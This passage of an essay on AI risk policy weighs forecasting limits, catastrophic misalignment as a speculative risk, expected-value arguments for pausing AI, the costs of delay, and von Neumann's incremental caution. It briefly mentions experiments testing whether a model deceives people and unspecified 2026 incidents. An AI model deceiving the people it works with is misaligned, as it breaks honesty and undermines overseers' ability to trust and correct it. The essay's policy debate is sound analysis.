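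Even excellent foresight would not solve the problem of management. People could have acted on lead after 1965 and on plastic after 1972 without better forecasts. AI that helps people find harms sooner may also help them invent new products sooner, and people can use it to make a persuasive case for doing nothing as easily as to write a warning. The argument that AI could improve foresight gives some reason for hope and is worth testing, but it isn't yet evidence that the pattern will change.

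### What poor forecasting says about predictions of disaster

If people forecast technology badly, they may also forecast disasters badly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the odds people give for an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate from the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI. Published estimates vary as a result. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

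"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. oliviahelens objects that AI risk is more like the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices rather than the path of one object. Both are probably partly right, since experiments can show whether a particular model deceives people, but not what every company will do with its successors.

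The objection to the numbers is sound, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Nobody treated uncertainty about the asteroid as a reason to stop tracking it. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the forecasts are worthless and the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent is right. That person should still put the risk at 1 percent. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, a thousand times lower.

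Reasoning from lopsided losses has limits. If every imaginable disaster counted, the argument would justify banning almost anything. It should apply only when competent people find a mechanism for the disaster plausible, and the incidents of 2026 are some evidence of one for AI. The size of a disaster supports a precaution only if there is reason to think the precaution makes the disaster less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could increase the risk, because many products would then share the same weaknesses.

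### The cost of waiting

If AI leads to better medicines, pausing its development will also mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. The United States has restricted useful technology out of fear before. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how the government limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

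A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to save lives overall. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and that a one-year pause postpones this benefit by a year, so a million more people die. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the pause saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 1 in 8,000. That threshold is low even without counting future generations, but the pause may achieve nothing if rivals carry on or if companies spend the year preparing to go faster.

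Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to restrict AI would delay it by a few months at most. Many people already know how to build AI models, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. To enforce a restriction, governments might have to control what researchers publish and which models people can download. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short pause while companies fix a known fault.

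Their own argument that adoption will be slow also makes a pause look less harmful. If firms need decades to absorb the AI that already exists, they would lose little in the meantime from a one-year pause in work on the most capable new systems. Rules also don't always slow a technology down. When American regulators set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. The harm caused by delay is a good reason to avoid careless restrictions, but there is still a case for delaying the few systems that might do irreversible damage.

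### Small, correct decisions

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on both the atomic bomb and early computers, considered most of these issues when AI barely existed. *Can we survive technology?* (1955) is mainly about nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. He thought that the danger lay in technological power itself, and that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to ban one and keep the other. An AI model that writes persuasive emails presents the same difficulty, since a request may not show whether the email is for sales or fraud.

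Von Neumann concluded that there was no cure for progress, and that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year. He added that most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong. For example, he worried that people would turn the climate into a weapon. Nobody has yet done so, but accidental warming has become a much larger problem.

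His advice fits the ozone treaty well, which governments strengthened as they learned more. But that method works only if mistakes are small and leave time to correct them, and the arguments about speed and irreversibility are reasons to doubt that either condition will hold for advanced AI. Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that people had come through similar tests before, but survivors could say that after any number of tests, so it doesn't show that people will come through the next one.

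LawAI, a research group, argues that governments should concentrate on keeping their options open because nobody knows what the most powerful AI systems will be able to do. Small measures can help them do this. A government that requires companies to report incidents, for example, will know more if it later has to decide whether to pause AI development.

Other modest-sounding measures are harder than they look. Nielsen considers taxing the danger that AI systems create, so that companies would bear some of the cost. That would require putting a price on the danger. Even for carbon dioxide, which can be measured, three successive American administrations valued the damage from a tonne at about $50, less than $10 and more than $200.
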